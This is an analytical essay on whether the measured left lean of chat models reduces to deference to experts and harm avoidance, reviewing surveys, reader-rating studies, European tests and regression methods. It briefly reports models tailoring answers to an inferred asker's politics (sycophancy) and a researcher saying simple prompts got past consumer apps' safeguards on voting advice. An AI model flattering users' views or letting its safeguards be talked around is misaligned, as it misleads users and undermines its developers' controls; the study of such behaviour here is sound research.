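# Whether the political lean of chat models comes down to deference to experts and avoidance of harm

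## The lean that has been measured in chat models

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to answer users as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. Researchers and newspapers regularly ask them political questions, and most report answers somewhat left of centre, usually by US standards. Here, *lean* means a measured tendency to give answers that one political side prefers, whatever the cause. An answer is *left-coded* if people on the left in a given country and year favour it more than people on the right do, and *right-coded* if people on the right favour it more. Neither label implies that the answer is wrong or that anything like party loyalty produced it.

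### How developers make a chat model

The first stage is pre-training. The developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each word from the words before it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the opening of a trade union leaflet or a sermon, it produces more of the same. Asking a base model for its opinion on taxation is slightly odd, but a researcher can measure which continuations it makes likely.

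Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with example conversations and train the model to imitate them. Then they collect ratings. People, or other models working from written rules, look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From these picks the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the common set-up, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

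$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Whatever raters and rule-writers reliably prefer ends up in the scores. That includes accuracy and politeness, and it could include a political tone that nobody asked for.

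Another layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a block of instructions that the developer or a business customer places ahead of the user's question. The consumer apps have their own system prompts and often include web search and a memory of earlier conversations. Programmers who use the same model through its API (the interface for building it into other software) can leave out or replace most of this, so two teams that both report on "ChatGPT" may have tested rather different setups.

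### Questionnaires, coded answers and readers' ratings

The simplest way to measure a lean is to give the model a political quiz written for people. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave three such quizzes to 26 models, ten times each. On the best known, the Political Compass, 96.3% of the models landed in the quadrant that is economically left and socially libertarian, and none landed in either quadrant on the right. On most axes, differences between models explained more than 90% of the variation in scores, so chance differences between runs cannot account for much of it.

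The meaning of the scores is less clear. The vertical axis of the Political Compass is supposed to measure how libertarian or authoritarian a model is, but across the models it had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the authority axis of a second quiz, SapplyValues. It correlated more strongly with that quiz's axis for cultural progressivism (r = −0.64). A model near the libertarian end of the Compass is therefore probably culturally progressive, but its attitude to state power is unknown. Even the two quizzes' economic axes correlated only moderately (r = 0.55).

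A more basic problem with quizzes, Rozado argues in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), is that forcing a model to choose among fixed responses does not resemble what users ordinarily do with it. Other researchers therefore let the model write freely, then code the text by hand, with another language model or by counting words. Rozado has compared the terms models use with those characteristic of each party's members of the US Congress. Developers have also automated such tests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used thousands of prompts to score six models on whether they treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini.

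A third option is to ask ordinary readers which way, if any, the answers slant. This costs far more than an automated score, but it avoids a problem with the companies' tests that Andrew Hall of Stanford raises in *AI's Political Architecture*. He argues that a model with a political bias may be poor at detecting that bias, and that the public has little reason to trust a company that grades its own product.

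### The Washington Post test and its replication

The most widely discussed recent measurement comes from the Washington Post, which collected free-form answers to a set of political questions from six models in June 2026. Its system prompt, among other instructions, limited each answer to only 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The Post labelled each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the left-only share for all six models, and Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) adds the other shares for four of them.

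| Model | Left-only | Both sides | Right-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | not given | not given |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 gave only one right-only answer, which makes up its 3%, so there were about 30 questions. The three-point gap between Claude and Grok therefore amounts to a single answer. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.5 backed single-payer health care and higher taxes on the wealthy, and like DeepSeek it argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. Arya leaned left, although Gab, a right-wing social media platform, advertises it as built on conservative principles. Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an antidote to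 "woke" AI, gave a right-only answer on trans rights that matched Musk's public position, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention on that topic.

The labels record only which arguments appear, so a model can mention both sides and still recommend the left-coded policy every time. Thirty words leave little room for a second argument. Some of the questions are also strange. One asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, with "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would presumably say no. Another set government control of college classes against academic freedom, but few conservatives would describe their view as support for government control.

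A critic of the test reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed the Post's conditions step by step. The left-only shares fell each time.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same prompt, rerun | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

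In the last condition GPT-5.5 gave arguments from both sides 81.1% of the time, and Claude did so every time. To exclude anything "fringe", the critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

For GPT-5.5, the largest single drop, 28 points, came from deleting the rest of the system prompt after removing the word limit, which is surprising because nothing in those instructions is political. Further trials suggested that the cause was a sentence telling the model not to give "the essay" a title. Essays often argue one side, so the word alone may have led the model to do the same, though the differences between wordings were within the margin of error. If such an incidental detail can change the result this much, the Post's 80% is weak evidence of what ChatGPT users normally read.

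The final step deserves more suspicion than the earlier ones because it changes the questions rather than the format. The percentages appear to come from five runs of 30 questions, with 19 questions left after the filter, so the filter probably removed more than a third of them. There is still good reason to use it, because a question on which nearly all Republicans also choose the "left" answer cannot distinguish a partisan model from one that agrees with almost everybody.

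Two-sided answers can still tilt, so the critic also applied stricter scores to the filtered set. At least some leftward preference appeared in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's, either because they favoured the left-leaning arguments or because they gave the others too little weight. Only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers, and none of Claude's, failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance. A separate score for each answer's overall position put 67.4% of GPT-5.5's at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left. On the same score, 81.1% of Claude's answers were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left. GPT-5.5 therefore went from one-sided answers to mostly two-sided ones with a mild leftward tilt.

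Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did this scoring, and they come from the same two companies as the models under test. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 178 of the Post's 180 original labels, and the critic checked samples by hand. These checks are respectable, but they mostly concern whether an answer presented one side or both, which is easier to judge than a slight preference. In a separate task, Sakhawat and colleagues had models rate news articles for bias, and the models often rated articles as left-leaning when the reference ratings placed them in the centre. Those models were older, and news articles differ from chatbot answers, but a scoring model with the same tendency would inflate a figure like 72.6%. Readers' own judgments are the natural way to check for this.

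### What American readers see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall collected such verdicts by putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, and that one widely used model leaned left on 24. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, as one would expect. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence, because a Democrat who rates an answer as slanted to the left is probably not just disagreeing with it.

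Asked about the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it, citing fairness and the value of human life, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated this answer as left-leaning. They rated a Gemini answer as neutral and an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted, so the method can register a slant in either direction.

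Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In a later run on models released up to late summer 2025, Hall reports, Grok was furthest to the left and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. In the Post's table a year later, Gemini is again the most balanced, but DeepSeek is near the top for left-only answers and Grok has more right-only answers than any other model. Some of the difference must come from new versions of the models and some from the method, but the two sets of results aren't enough to separate these effects.

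Hall grants that perceived slant differs from error, since readers may find a false answer neutral or a plain statement of fact biased. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that the readers were merely reacting to facts they disliked, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve. That seems right for the death penalty but is less obvious for school vouchers, where evidence about pupils' results is relevant. Instructing the models to take a neutral stance reduced the perceived slant, and the answers then contained more words such as "complex" and "balance".

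### Denmark and Sweden

Most of this evidence is American, and a model that counts as left-wing in the United States can be near the political center elsewhere. Support for public funding of health care is the standard example. Tests that compare models with European parties therefore help show whether the lean also appears by other countries' standards, though their results do not all agree.

In February and March 2026, a Danish group led by Stephanie Brandl tested several leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on statements from Danish candidate tests, the online questionnaires that let voters compare their answers with politicians'. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that every model came out at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.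 The researchers then turned politicians' own answers into fictitious voters and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre, and Liberal Alliance on the economic right. Some models never gave first place to the Conservatives or Venstre, two established centre-right parties. A simple preference for the left would not produce that pattern. Limited knowledge of Danish politics may have contributed, since most of the models learned mainly from English-language sources.

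Swedish results look more neutral still. Before the 2026 parliamentary election, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology had six models carry out 77 kinds of writing task, from analyses to opinion pieces, on 107 political issues. The team coded the resulting texts, about 148,000 in all, as for, against or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models showed no clear preference for any party and that most were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT mostly wrote neutral texts. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. The Danish and Swedish findings may well both be correct, because ticking a box on a candidate test is a very different task from drafting a social media post.

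### Models from the autumn of 2026

The newest figures, from the US midterm elections, appear to be the most extreme. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people experience in the app. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' safeguards, and that the results were then largely similar.

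Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol still named the Democrat in 24 races, named the Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok made no choice in 27 and named the Democrat in the other three. Grok's Republican choices with search on seem to have come largely from what it searched for and found, which in 39% of answers included a Christian conservative voter guide. Thirty races is a small sample, and each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of hidden text that Parikh could neither read nor remove. Even with those limits, the difference between the models is large, and only GPT kept its lean without search.

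Ordinary users see much less of this. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 people in five states put election questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts just before the vote. Their report *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) counts an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, although with memory switched on the answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party. A week after the election, the team asked whom the user *should have* voted for, given some stated priority. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and that most of those favoured Democrats. Both sets of figures are preliminary.

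An explanation of the lean has to account for a tendency that most methods detect and that readers from both American parties recognise. It also has to account for why the lean is close to absent in Gemini, and why in GPT-5.5 it shrinks from one-sided answers to a mild preference once the model can answer at more length. The same explanation must cover very different kinds of question, since evidence can settle a good deal about vaccines but rather little about the death penalty. The critic who reran the Post's test suggests several causes, including deference to expert consensus and training to avoid harm. If those two produced the whole pattern, there would be no need to suppose that the models favour a political side.

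## What it would mean for the lean to reduce to other norms

The *reduction claim* is that two norms account for the whole lean, leaving no partisan ideology to explain. The first, *expert deference*, is giving an answer because scientific or institutional consensus supports it. The second, a *harm-avoidance norm*, is a trained rule or habit of refusing, softening or opposing whatever seems likely to hurt people.

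The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives J.J.C. Smart's influential formula, that one thing reduces to another only if it does not exist "over and above" the other. In most reductions, the reduced thing remains real. If thoughts reduce to brain states, there are still thoughts. A few reductions eliminate something instead, as when doctors stopped attributing mental illness to demons. If the lean of chat models reduces to deference to experts and avoidance of harm, the lean is still real and readers will still notice it, but partisan ideology is not needed to explain it. Evidence that the lean exists therefore doesn't refute the reduction claim, and the lean could be unacceptable even if the claim is true.

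### Three readings of the claim

On the *causal reading*, the two norms made the models lean left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) cautiously supports this for deference to experts, suggesting that models may lean left partly because they learn from text that reflects a dominant expert consensus, which agrees with progressive views on various issues. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) makes the much stronger claim that systems trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily" lean left. Gemini may be a counterexample, since Google presumably wants it to be harmless and honest too, yet American readers rated its answers as close to neutral on average. Its lean depends on the test, though. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026)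 found Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the furthest left of six models on the Political Compass. Hagendorff also allows that developers might approximate neutrality, so he could reply that any balance in Gemini's answers comes from something Google added to counteract the norms. That reply would weaken his claim, because the norms would then produce a lean only when nothing else interferes.

Testing the causal reading requires experiments on the models themselves. Ideally, a developer would train two copies of a model that differ only in their harm rules and compare the answers. Outsiders can rarely do that, but they can compare a base model with the chat model made from it, or delete an instruction and repeat the question. The first comparison isn't enough to confirm the reading, because post-training also introduces the raters' preferences and the example conversations, among other things.

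On the *predictive reading*, the model's history does not matter. The lean reduces to the other norms if, once you know which answer has expert support and which one avoids harm, learning which answer is left-coded does not help you predict the model's choice. To test this, a researcher needs to code many questions without looking at the model's answers, and include enough questions for which the expert-supported, harm-avoiding and left-coded answers are not all the same.

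On the *meaning reading*, calling a model left-leaning means only that it follows the norms. Hagendorff moves toward this reading when he concludes that the label "bias" misconstrues alignment, the practice of training models to uphold chosen values. His objection to the word is reasonable. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, note that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality, which nobody has defined well. But they still measure the models' politics as a pattern of positions.

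No experiment can establish the meaning reading, and one conceivable counterexample would refute it. If Republicans came to trust epidemiologists more than Democrats do, a model that follows epidemiologists would give right-coded answers about vaccines without having changed. "Follows experts" and "leans left" therefore can't mean the same thing, at least if "left" refers to what people on the left favour in a given country and year. Someone could instead define the left by principles such as preventing harm and reducing inequality. That would make the meaning reading more plausible, but largely by definition, and it wouldn't show whether a model favours Democrats.

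The causal reading can also be true when the predictive one is false, and the reverse. Suppose training to avoid harm made a model lean left on guns and health care, and the lean then spread to questions where no obvious harm is at stake, such as how many justices the Supreme Court should have. The norms would have caused the lean without predicting all of it. Or suppose raters rewarded left-leaning answers out of partisanship, but only on questions where those answers also had expert support. Expert opinion would then predict every answer without having caused any of them. Of the three readings, the predictive one bears most directly on whether any partisan ideology is left over after accounting for the norms.

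### What a partisan model would do

*Partisan ideology* here means a disposition to favour one political side's positions, people or party beyond what the model's other norms explain. The definition is useful only if observable signs could show whether a model has this disposition.

Political scientists often start from constraint, which Converse defined in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) as the success you would have in predicting a person's other attitudes from one you already know. In his example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive income taxes. Converse thought logic explains little of this. Broad "crowning postures", such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, link some opinions. People also acquire opinions in packages, and often learn which opinions go together without learning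 why. The packages change over time. By 1964 the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

People disagree about how much a package of political positions rests on principle. In the Jack Miller Center's *An interview with Hyrum and Verlan Lewis*, the Lewises argue that distinct issues go together for social reasons, and reject the "essentialist" view that a single spectrum captures what politics is about. They point out that a person can favour more gun control and more drug control, both to stop violence.

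If preventing harm were the essence of the American left, a harm-avoidance norm and a left ideology would favour the same answer nearly everywhere, and no test could separate them. But if the left's positions are grouped together partly because of accidental alliances, they include some that a harm-avoidance norm would not favour, and a model that also takes those positions has picked up the ideology. Drug policy may be an example. A simple norm against harm favours restricting both guns and drugs, while the American left is generally readier than the right to restrict guns and to relax drug laws. This test works only if the norm is simple. Supporters of looser drug laws call their own approach "harm reduction", so researchers must decide which answer counts as avoiding harm before they see the model's answer.

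A model can count as partisan without having perfectly consistent political views, since few people have them. Aldahoul and colleagues cite classic studies in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds correlations of only 0.21 to 0.36 between users' economic and social positions in three collections of chatbot conversations.

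Aldahoul and colleagues tested 43 models on congressional bills, Supreme Court cases and survey questions, and found that moderate overall scores came from strongly partisan positions that offset each other. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Such a model has strong positions but little constraint among them, so "partisan" describes it poorly.

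Constraint alone can't define partisanship, because following any broad norm also makes answers correlate across issues. As Converse observed, two attitudes may correlate only because both are linked to some third thing. Constraint is evidence of partisanship when it links issues that neither expert deference nor harm avoidance connects.

Loyalty is easier to isolate. Converse imagines a person who likes a party and is pleased that it supports a policy they favour. If the party then changes sides on the policy, the person will probably either like the party less or change their own position, and the attitude they keep is the more central one. A researcher can put a model in a similar position by attributing the same policy to the Democrats in one prompt and to the Republicans in another. If the model's answer changes with the party named, it shows loyalty, whatever the merits of the policy.

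A partisan model would also tend to favour one side where neither norm gives it a reason to, as in the question about the size of the Supreme Court. So a model has a partisan ideology to the extent that, with expert support and harm held fixed, its answers follow one side's package of positions across unrelated issues, change with the party label, or favour one side when neither norm applies. If its answers do none of these more often than chance would produce, it has no partisan ideology. A model can show only some of these signs. For example, it might hold most of the Democratic positions on policy and still describe Republican politicians as fairly as Democratic ones.

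Törnberg and Schimmel propose that models partly give the answer they predict the person asking wants. If they are right, the two norms don't account for the whole lean, but the rest need not be partisan. The reduction claim combines two statements, that the norms are enough to explain the lean and that the models have no partisan ideology, and refuting the first does not refute the second.

### Whether a system without a political history can be partisan

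Some researchers doubt that these terms apply to software at all. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) measured the lean of eleven models but warned that these are "mere statistical machines" with no agenda and no intent behind the opinions they produce. Aldahoul and colleagues describe pressures that give human ideology some of its coherence and that models lack. People are uncomfortable holding conflicting views, see party and community as part of who they are, and lose credibility if they contradict themselves in public. Any consistency in a chat model's answers is instead a by-product of its training.

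Political scientists don't observe inner conviction in people either. They place legislators on a scale by their recorded votes and judges by their decisions. Aldahoul and colleagues treat models the same way. They use "ideology" as shorthand for a relatively stable pattern of expressed positions and make no claim about hidden beliefs.

Some philosophers would go further and count a suitable pattern as belief or desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for dispositionalists, to believe or want something is to have the right dispositions, which on narrow versions of the view do not include conscious experience. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them.

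The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested that last idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They used some of the outputs to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other outputs. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

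These were beliefs about matters of fact, and a model's stance on abortion may well be less orderly, but the same method applies. Describing a model as "partisan" is useful only if a left–right score predicts its answers better than expert opinion and harm already do.

A model's positions depend heavily on wording and on the role a prompt assigns to it, so Aldahoul and colleagues describe a family of response patterns rather than one fixed ideology. Faulborn and colleagues gave models each political statement and its reverse. By their definition, a model that agrees with both is not ideological, because nobody could reliably place it on a scale. Anyone who calls a model partisan should therefore say under which instructions it showed that lean, and check that it doesn't agree with whatever statement it is given.

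### The claim as a regression

The predictive reading can take a mathematical form. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that the researcher tosses a coin to decide which one to label +1 and which −1. Let Y be the model's answer to question i. E is +1 or −1 depending on which answer experts support, and 0 if they support neither. H does the same for the harm-avoiding answer, and P marks the left-coded one. Then

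$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y_i=+1)}{\Pr(Y_i=-1)} = \beta_E E_i + \beta_H H_i + \beta_P P_i$$

Each coefficient measures how strongly one consideration affects the answer when the other two stay fixed. The reduction claim is that the coefficient on P is zero. If it is positive, the model gives left-coded answers more often than we would expect from expert opinion and harm alone.

P is the easiest of the three to code, because opinion surveys record it. In one of their tests, Törnberg and Schimmel defined the Democratic answer as the option whose support among Democrats most exceeded its support among Republicans. Coding E requires published consensus statements or surveys of specialists. H is the hardest to code, and probably needs raters from both parties to judge which answer risks hurting people, without the raters knowing what the model said.

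The effects of the three considerations can't be separated using only questions where all three favor the same answer. On climate change, the answer that most climate scientists support is also the one that avoids harm and the one that Democrats prefer. With E, H and P all equal, only the sum of the coefficients affects the prediction. If the sum is 3, the chat model gives the shared answer about 95% of the time, whether expert deference contributes all 3, each consideration contributes 1, or partisanship contributes all 3. Ten thousand more questions of this sort would give a very precise estimate of the sum but no information about how much each consideration contributes.

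Even with a better mix of questions, a positive coefficient on P can be spurious. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) gives the example of swimming pool deaths, which rise with ice cream sales because heat increases both. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the link, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt leaves some of it. In simulations of 120 days using such ratings, ice cream sales still predicted deaths 92% of the time. Larger samples make false positives more likely, because they shrink the standard error without removing the bias. With 30,000 observations, the false positive rate was 25% instead of the intended 5%, even with correlations of only 0.2 and a fairly good reliability of 0.8.

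This error is easy to make with chat models, because a researcher can easily collect tens of thousands of answers, while E and H rest on approximate judgments. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for measurement error. Mistakes can also favour the reduction claim. If the coders tend to treat left-coded answers as the expert or harmless ones, E and H will absorb a partisan preference and the coefficient on P will shrink towards zero. And if the codes disagree on only a handful of questions, an estimate near zero may just reflect a wide margin of error.

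The regression also can't show what caused what. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* notes that the same statistical test applies whether the control variable is a common cause, a step in a causal chain or a rival predictor. A coefficient of zero on P would therefore support the predictive reading without settling whether the causal reading is true.

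### A hundred questions

An invented example shows why a total score is so uninformative. Experts favour the left-coded answer on 50 of 100 questions, the right-coded answer on 10, and neither on 40. One model follows the experts whenever they favour an answer and splits evenly on the rest. Another ignores the experts and answers left 70% of the time on every question, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.85 on P and zero on E and H. Both models give about 70 left-coded answers.

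| Experts favour | Questions | Left answers, expert-following model | Left answers, 70%-left model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left-coded answer | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| The right-coded answer | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Neither | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Both models score 70, so the total alone can't distinguish them. They differ sharply on the 10 questions with right-coded expert answers. A model with a 70% chance of answering left on each question would give no left answers to those ten only about six times in a million. The gap is proportionally smaller on the 40 open questions, with 20 left answers against 28. The models also differ on the first 50, but that is weaker evidence against partisanship in general, because a partisan model could easily be more partisan on well-known issues and give the left answer to all 50.

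If the harm-avoiding answer is left-coded on 16 of the 40 open questions, and harm isn't at stake on the other 24, a model that defers to experts and avoids harm gives 16 left answers on the first group and 12 on the second, for a total of 28. A model that follows experts but answers left 70% of the time when they favour neither side also gives 28. The two models match on every line of the table above, at 50, 0 and 28, although only the second has a partisan preference. The difference appears only when the 40 questions are split by whether harm is at stake.

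| Model | Left answers where harm avoidance favours the left (16) | Left answers where neither norm applies (24) | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows experts and avoids harm | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Follows experts, otherwise 70% left | 11.2 | 16.8 | 28 |

More generally, if harm avoidance favours the left-coded answer on *a* of the 40 questions and the right-coded answer on *b*, a model that follows both norms gives 20 + (*a* − *b*)/2 left-coded answers. The total depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, so it stays at 20 if the two are equal, however many questions harm avoidance decides.

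A harm-avoidance norm can also hide partisanship. If the norm leads a model to give the right-coded answer on 11 of the 40 questions, and the model gives the left-coded answer on 70% of the other 29, it will give about 20 left-coded answers in total and look balanced.

### Cases in which the explanations differ

The useful evidence therefore comes from *diverging cases*, which are questions or experiments where the two norms, deference to experts and avoidance of harm, predict a different answer from a partisan ideology. The table assumes a left-wing partisan. Where it mentions only one norm, the other must favour neither answer.

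| Diverging case | The two norms predict | Partisan ideology predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts favour the right-coded answer | The right-coded answer | The left-coded answer, or weaker agreement with experts than usual |
| Experts favour neither answer and no harm is at stake | An even split, or no side taken | Mostly left-coded answers |
| The harm-avoiding answer is right-coded | The right-coded answer | The left-coded answer |
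| The expert consensus moves from the left-coded to the right-coded answer | The answer moves with it | The answer stays where it was |
| The policy is the same but the party names are swapped | No change | The answer follows the party |
| Matched requests concern a politician from each party | Equal treatment | Better treatment for one side |
| A developer removes both norms | The lean disappears | Some lean remains |

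Factual questions suit the first row best. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) observes that opinion questions show which positions a model appears to endorse, but not whether ideology distorts its reasoning about checkable claims. When a question has a verifiable answer and experts favor the right's position, a partisan model can be wrong in a particular direction.

The party-label test detects only party loyalty. A model that prefers left-wing policies but has no attachment to the Democrats would also give the same answer under either party's name, so passing the test doesn't rule out a broader ideological preference. *Polistemics* (2026) uses a variant that replaces real party names with labels such as "Party A" but keeps the evidence the same. If the model then stops treating the parties unequally, the names caused the unequal treatment.

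Changing who asks the question tests another possible explanation, sycophancy, in which the model gives answers the asker will like. Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions and answer options fixed and added a short preamble that identified the asker as, for instance, a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. Deference to experts, avoidance of harm and a fixed ideology give no reason for the answers to change with the asker, but a sycophantic model's answers should move towards the asker's side.

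Cases are hardest to interpret when deference to experts conflicts with avoidance of harm. Many economists expect rent control to reduce the supply of housing, but ending it could force some tenants out of their homes. A model that defends rent control may be favouring the left, or it may be giving more weight to the immediate harm to tenants than to the economists' forecast. Its answer can help researchers estimate how it ranks the two norms, but only after they have used other questions to establish whether it also has a political preference.

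## Deference to experts as a source of the lean

People who attribute the lean to deference tend to mention "experts" and "the evidence" together. But expert opinion can conflict with the evidence, and official bodies sometimes disagree with both. In some current disputes, whether a model's answer is left-coded or right-coded depends on whether it follows experts, the evidence, or official bodies.

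### Evidence, researchers and institutions

A model *follows the evidence* if it gives the answer that the available studies and records best support. It *follows researchers* if it gives the answer that most of the qualified people in the field would give, and it *follows institutions* if it repeats the position of official bodies or the established press. The last two are both forms of expert deference. A model that follows the evidence will usually agree with the experts too, but it would give the same answer without their agreement.

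On most questions, a model would give the same answer whether it followed researchers, the US government or the evidence itself. The origin of COVID-19 is an exception. Most virologists think that the virus reached people from animals. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory accident was more likely, and that April the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. Nobody has identified the infected animals or shown that a laboratory held the virus before the outbreak. A model that follows researchers would answer "animals", while one that follows the US government would answer "a laboratory". A model that follows the evidence would give probabilities, perhaps favouring animals, and explain what evidence is missing.

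Republicans are more likely than Democrats to believe that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, so a model that defers to the US government on this question gives the right-coded answer, while one that defers to virologists gives the left-coded answer. Vaccines now raise a similar problem. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to describe the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based, although large studies have found no link. If a model has information about the change and still answers that vaccines do not cause autism, it isn't simply deferring to that agency.

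Anyone testing whether the lean comes down to deference to experts and avoidance of harm must choose a standard for who counts as an expert before coding which answer experts support. On the origin of COVID-19, switching the standard from virologists to the White House would reverse the coding, so the same answer would change from deferring to experts to contradicting them.

### How deference could enter a model

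Pre-training is the first stage at which a model could learn to defer to experts. Developers commonly filter web text for quality and repeat reference works such as Wikipedia more often than ordinary pages. Wikipedia's sourcing rules favour academic publications and established news organisations, so its articles mostly reflect those sources' positions. The critic who reran the Washington Post's test suggests that models come to prefer sources whose credibility is easy to recognise, including journals, public health agencies and mainstream newspapers. Training on that mixture of sources would make a model more likely to follow researchers and institutions without distinguishing between them.

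Post-training then makes the style of a helpful assistant the default, and that style is much closer to an encyclopaedia's than to that of a conspiracy theorist's blog. A model may therefore repeat institutional positions because they are common in that style of writing, even if nobody rewarded it for agreeing with any particular institution.

Raters can teach deference more directly. A person comparing two answers about a medicine may have only a few minutes and can't review the clinical trials, so they sensibly check a health agency's page. Suppose that 80% of the time, raters choose the answer that agrees with that page. Under the standard formula for reward models, this corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of the agency's answer. The raters may believe they are rewarding accuracy, and mostly they are, but further training then pushes the chat model to agree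 with the agency even where the agency is mistaken.

Developers also use ready-made collections of true and false statements for training and testing. The people who compile them decide what counts as true, usually by consulting a reference work or textbook. This makes no practical difference for the boiling point of water, but on a disputed question the reference work's position gets labeled as the correct answer. The model cannot distinguish a label based on evidence from one based on authority.

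### What the developers' own rules ask for

Written rules are easier to inspect because some companies publish them. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic asks for something close to the opposite of institutional deference. Claude should be as confident as the evidence warrants, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to".

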